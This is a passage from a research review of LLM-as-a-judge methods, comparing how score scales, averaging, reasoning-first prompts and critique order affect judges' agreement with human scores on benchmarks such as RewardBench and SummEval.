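Ties are common enough for the lost information to matter. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges score the two responses in each pair separately. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the response that GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were ties. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27%. For most judges, probability-weighted averages did at least as well as ordinary scores.

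When a provider does not reveal the probabilities, averaging sampled answers can substitute for them, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) compared single GPT-4o answers at temperature 0 with averages of five sampled answers. Averaging raised the correlation with human scores from 0.635 to 0.666 with reasoning and from 0.636 to 0.664 without it. Stureborg and colleagues found that averaging ten GPT-4 answers raised Kendall's tau from 0.339 to 0.397 on a five-point scale but lowered it from 0.428 to 0.389 on a ten-point scale. One explanation is that a single answer on a coarse scale loses more information about the model's judgment, so averaging can recover more.

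### Reasoning and well-defined criteria

Yamauchi and colleagues also tested whether reasoning can make up for a vague prompt. GPT-4o scored responses from BiGGen Bench, a benchmark in which each task has its own hand-written scoring criteria. The full prompt included these criteria and an example answer worth 5 out of 5. The researchers removed one or both, and compared the scores GPT-4o gave after reasoning with those it gave without reasoning. This table gives the correlation with human scores and, in brackets, Krippendorff's alpha for five repeated scores of the same response.

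| Prompt contains | Score only | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and model answer | 0.664 (0.912) | 0.666 (0.908) |
| Model answer only | 0.570 (0.818) | 0.591 (0.909) |
| Criteria only | 0.641 (0.910) | 0.638 (0.921) |
| Neither | 0.422 (0.833) | 0.487 (0.896) |

Chain-of-thought reasoning made no useful difference to agreement with human scores when the criteria were well defined. It helped when they were not, especially if the model answer was also missing, but even then the gain was only about a quarter of what the full prompt added. When GPT-4o reasons about a response without a definition, it probably infers what a good response would contain. A written definition supplies this directly and more accurately.

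This result comes from one model on one benchmark, but it suggests why earlier studies disagree. Reasoning may appear to help in studies that define the criteria briefly and appear useless in studies that define them in detail. An evaluator who adds both reasoning steps and more detailed definitions to a prompt also can't tell whether the reasoning caused any improvement.

Reasoning may make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. The dialogue tests in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* showed this gain in consistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that judges wrote before choosing between answers, and most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard comparisons, the weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few strong ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed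 as consistent or improved slightly.

### A critique before or after the verdict

Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on checklists for medical and scientific answers, with a critique before the verdict, a critique after it, and no critique. The judge checked one criterion per call and answered true or false. Putting the critique after the verdict was the most accurate in five of eight settings.

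Giving the verdict before the critique, rather than after it, also made the judges more lenient. They correctly passed more of the criteria that an answer met, but also wrongly passed more of those it missed. The accuracy figures again measure agreement with three stronger language models, so a lenient judge's accuracy might have risen partly because its standards were closer to theirs.

In seven of eight settings, the critique fitted the verdict better when the model wrote it after the verdict. The better fit does not make the critique a more accurate account of the decision, because the model only has to justify a verdict it has already given. A critique written first may raise points on both sides, and the verdict may not follow from them.

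In the study's training experiments, verdict-first judges produced the best small language model, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons. They did so in all eight comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, but in only four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes inaccurate critiques, which then lead it to wrong verdicts. Another possible reason is that GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model. If it reasoned before its visible answer, the order of critique and verdict in that answer would matter less.

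Repeated calls agreed most often when the judge wrote no critique. But Yamauchi and colleagues found that reasoning made GPT-4o's repeated scores more consistent on BiGGen Bench when the prompt lacked criteria, and on EvalBiasBench when it lacked a reference answer. Reasoning made little difference when the prompt included both criteria and a reference answer.

### Hidden reasoning on tasks with checkable answers

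A hybrid model that can reason before answering or answer at once offers a cleaner comparison, because the judge and the prompt can stay the same. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, switched reasoning on and off in three small Qwen3 models. The judges chose between two answers from RewardBench, and each pair appeared in both orders. These are the percentages of correct choices:

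| Category | 1.7B: off | 1.7B: on | 4B: off | 4B: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |

Both models made their largest or nearly largest gains in the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. A judge can work through a calculation or trace a program and then choose the answer that matches. Hard chat pairs often contain a subtle error that a careful reader can find. On ordinary chat, where the choice depends more on general quality, the 4B model gained only one point, though it had little room to improve.

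On safety, a detailed definition helped more than reasoning. When the prompt listed what counts as a proper refusal, the 4B model's accuracy without reasoning rose to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% with reasoning but no list. This fits the results from BiGGen Bench, since a judge cannot deduce a particular safety policy by reasoning about an answer.

Jayarao and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the prompt. One was that the assistant that wrote the answer volunteers at an animal shelter. This resembles a test for a halo effect, because the remark is favorable to the writer but irrelevant to the answer's quality. With such remarks, the 4B model's consistency averaged 89.2% without reasoning and 93.8% with it. The largest improvement, from 84.4% to 96.6%, was on mathematics and code, while consistency on ordinary chat rose by less than one percentage point. Reasoning may protect a judge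 from distractions mainly when the judge can work out the right answer, which it can't do when scoring fluency.

### Hidden reasoning and scores for qualities of a text

Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, tested scoring closer to what evaluators of minutes need. They had reasoning and non-reasoning models score SummEval summaries with G-Eval's prompts, one criterion at a time. The table gives Kendall's tau between the models' scores and human scores. The R1 versions of Llama and Qwen are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

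| Judge | Reasons first? | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.462 | 0.331 | 0.356 | 0.446 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.381 | 0.565 | 0.157 | 0.303 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.487 | 0.293 | 0.284 | 0.437 |
| R1 Llama 70B | Yes | 0.380 | 0.228 | 0.330 | 0.322 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 0.372 | 0.449 | 0.348 | 0.404 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | Yes | 0.293 | 0.540 | 0.281 | 0.304 |
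| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.321 | 0.430 | 0.263 | 0.370 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 0.478 | 0.237 | 0.313 | 0.315 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 0.482 | 0.242 | 0.311 | 0.311 |

The reasoning model in each pair did worse on relevance. Two of the four reasoning models did much better on consistency, the easiest of the four criteria to check because the judge can compare each statement with the article. But the other two did worse on it, so reasoning doesn't reliably help with factual checking. Results for coherence and fluency also varied between pairs.

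These pairs of models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason. For example, DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, which could have changed how it scores fluency even without reasoning. The o3-mini runs are a better test because they use the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Its results at low and high effort differ by no more than 0.005 on any criterion.

More reasoning effort helped o3-mini judge translations, where the prompt required it to find and classify individual errors before scoring. Its correlation with human scores rose from 0.471 to 0.577 for English to German and from 0.491 to 0.568 for Chinese to English, but hardly changed for Hebrew to English. The contrast with SummEval suggests that longer reasoning helps when a judge has particular errors to look for. The comparison does not show how the model would perform without reasoning, since even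 the low setting includes some.

DeepSeek-R1's scores may also reflect a halo effect. Its agreement with human scores was 0.565 on consistency but only 0.157 on fluency. If it reasoned at length about factual errors and then lowered its fluency scores because of them, those scores would agree poorly with human fluency scores. GPT-3.5 behaved this way when Hu and colleagues put false statements into well-written texts. But R1 might instead be bad at judging fluency. Comparing its fluency scores with human consistency scores, as in the Campbell and Fiske test, would help distinguish these explanations.

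### Reasoning and the correlation between criteria

No known study measures between-criteria correlation with and without reasoning while keeping the model, definitions and scale the same. The closest comparisons all change something else or measure something else. The AutoMin organisers' two prompts used different definitions, and the model probably gave its scores before any reasoning with both. Seßler and colleagues found lower correlations for o1 than for GPT-4o, but those are different models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used each provider's default reasoning setting, and the company that relayed the requests to DeepSeek did not document that model's default.

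*RubricEval* provides slightly more direct evidence, from yes-or-no checklists. Joint scoring lowered the judges' accuracy by about as much whether or not they explained each verdict first. If mixing up the criteria were the main cause of this loss, and reasoning kept them apart, explanations should have reduced it. But accuracy measures dependence between criteria only indirectly.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation that rises with reasoning, but between judges, not criteria. Nine models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for which the right answer was known. With a chain-of-thought prompt, their errors correlated at 0.456 on average. Nine such judges carry about as much independent information as

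9 / (1 + 8 · 0.456) = 1.94 judges.

With other changes to the prompt, the figure was as high as 2.18. Reasoning therefore doesn't automatically make errors more independent, and different models may still make the same mistake after reasoning. This doesn't establish whether one model's errors on adequacy and fluency behave similarly.

When a judge gives both scores in one answer, a single analysis can influence both, just as a general impression would. Suppose a judge scores the booking-system minutes many times. In half of the runs, it focuses on the missing postponement and gives a 2 for adequacy and a 4 for fluency. In the other half, it focuses on the clear writing and gives a 3 for adequacy and a 5 for fluency. The two scores are perfectly correlated across the runs, although the minutes never change.

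This suggests a test that needs no human scores. An evaluator could have a judge score each set of minutes many times, with and without reasoning first, and correlate the adequacy and fluency scores across the repeated answers for each set. Real differences in quality can't contribute to that correlation, because the text is always the same. If the correlation were higher when the judge reasons first, that would mean the reasoning makes the two scores vary together more from run to run. The test would miss any impression that the judge forms every time, so it could supplement comparisons across texts but not replace them.

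Larionov and colleagues had an o3-mini judge score the same summaries on four criteria at three levels of reasoning effort. These scores are enough to calculate whether more reasoning changes the correlation between criteria across texts, but the paper reports only their agreement with human scores. Because each criterion had its own prompt, the calculation would show whether reasoning changes the influence of an overall impression of the summary on all four scores, but not whether it weakens anchoring on earlier scores.
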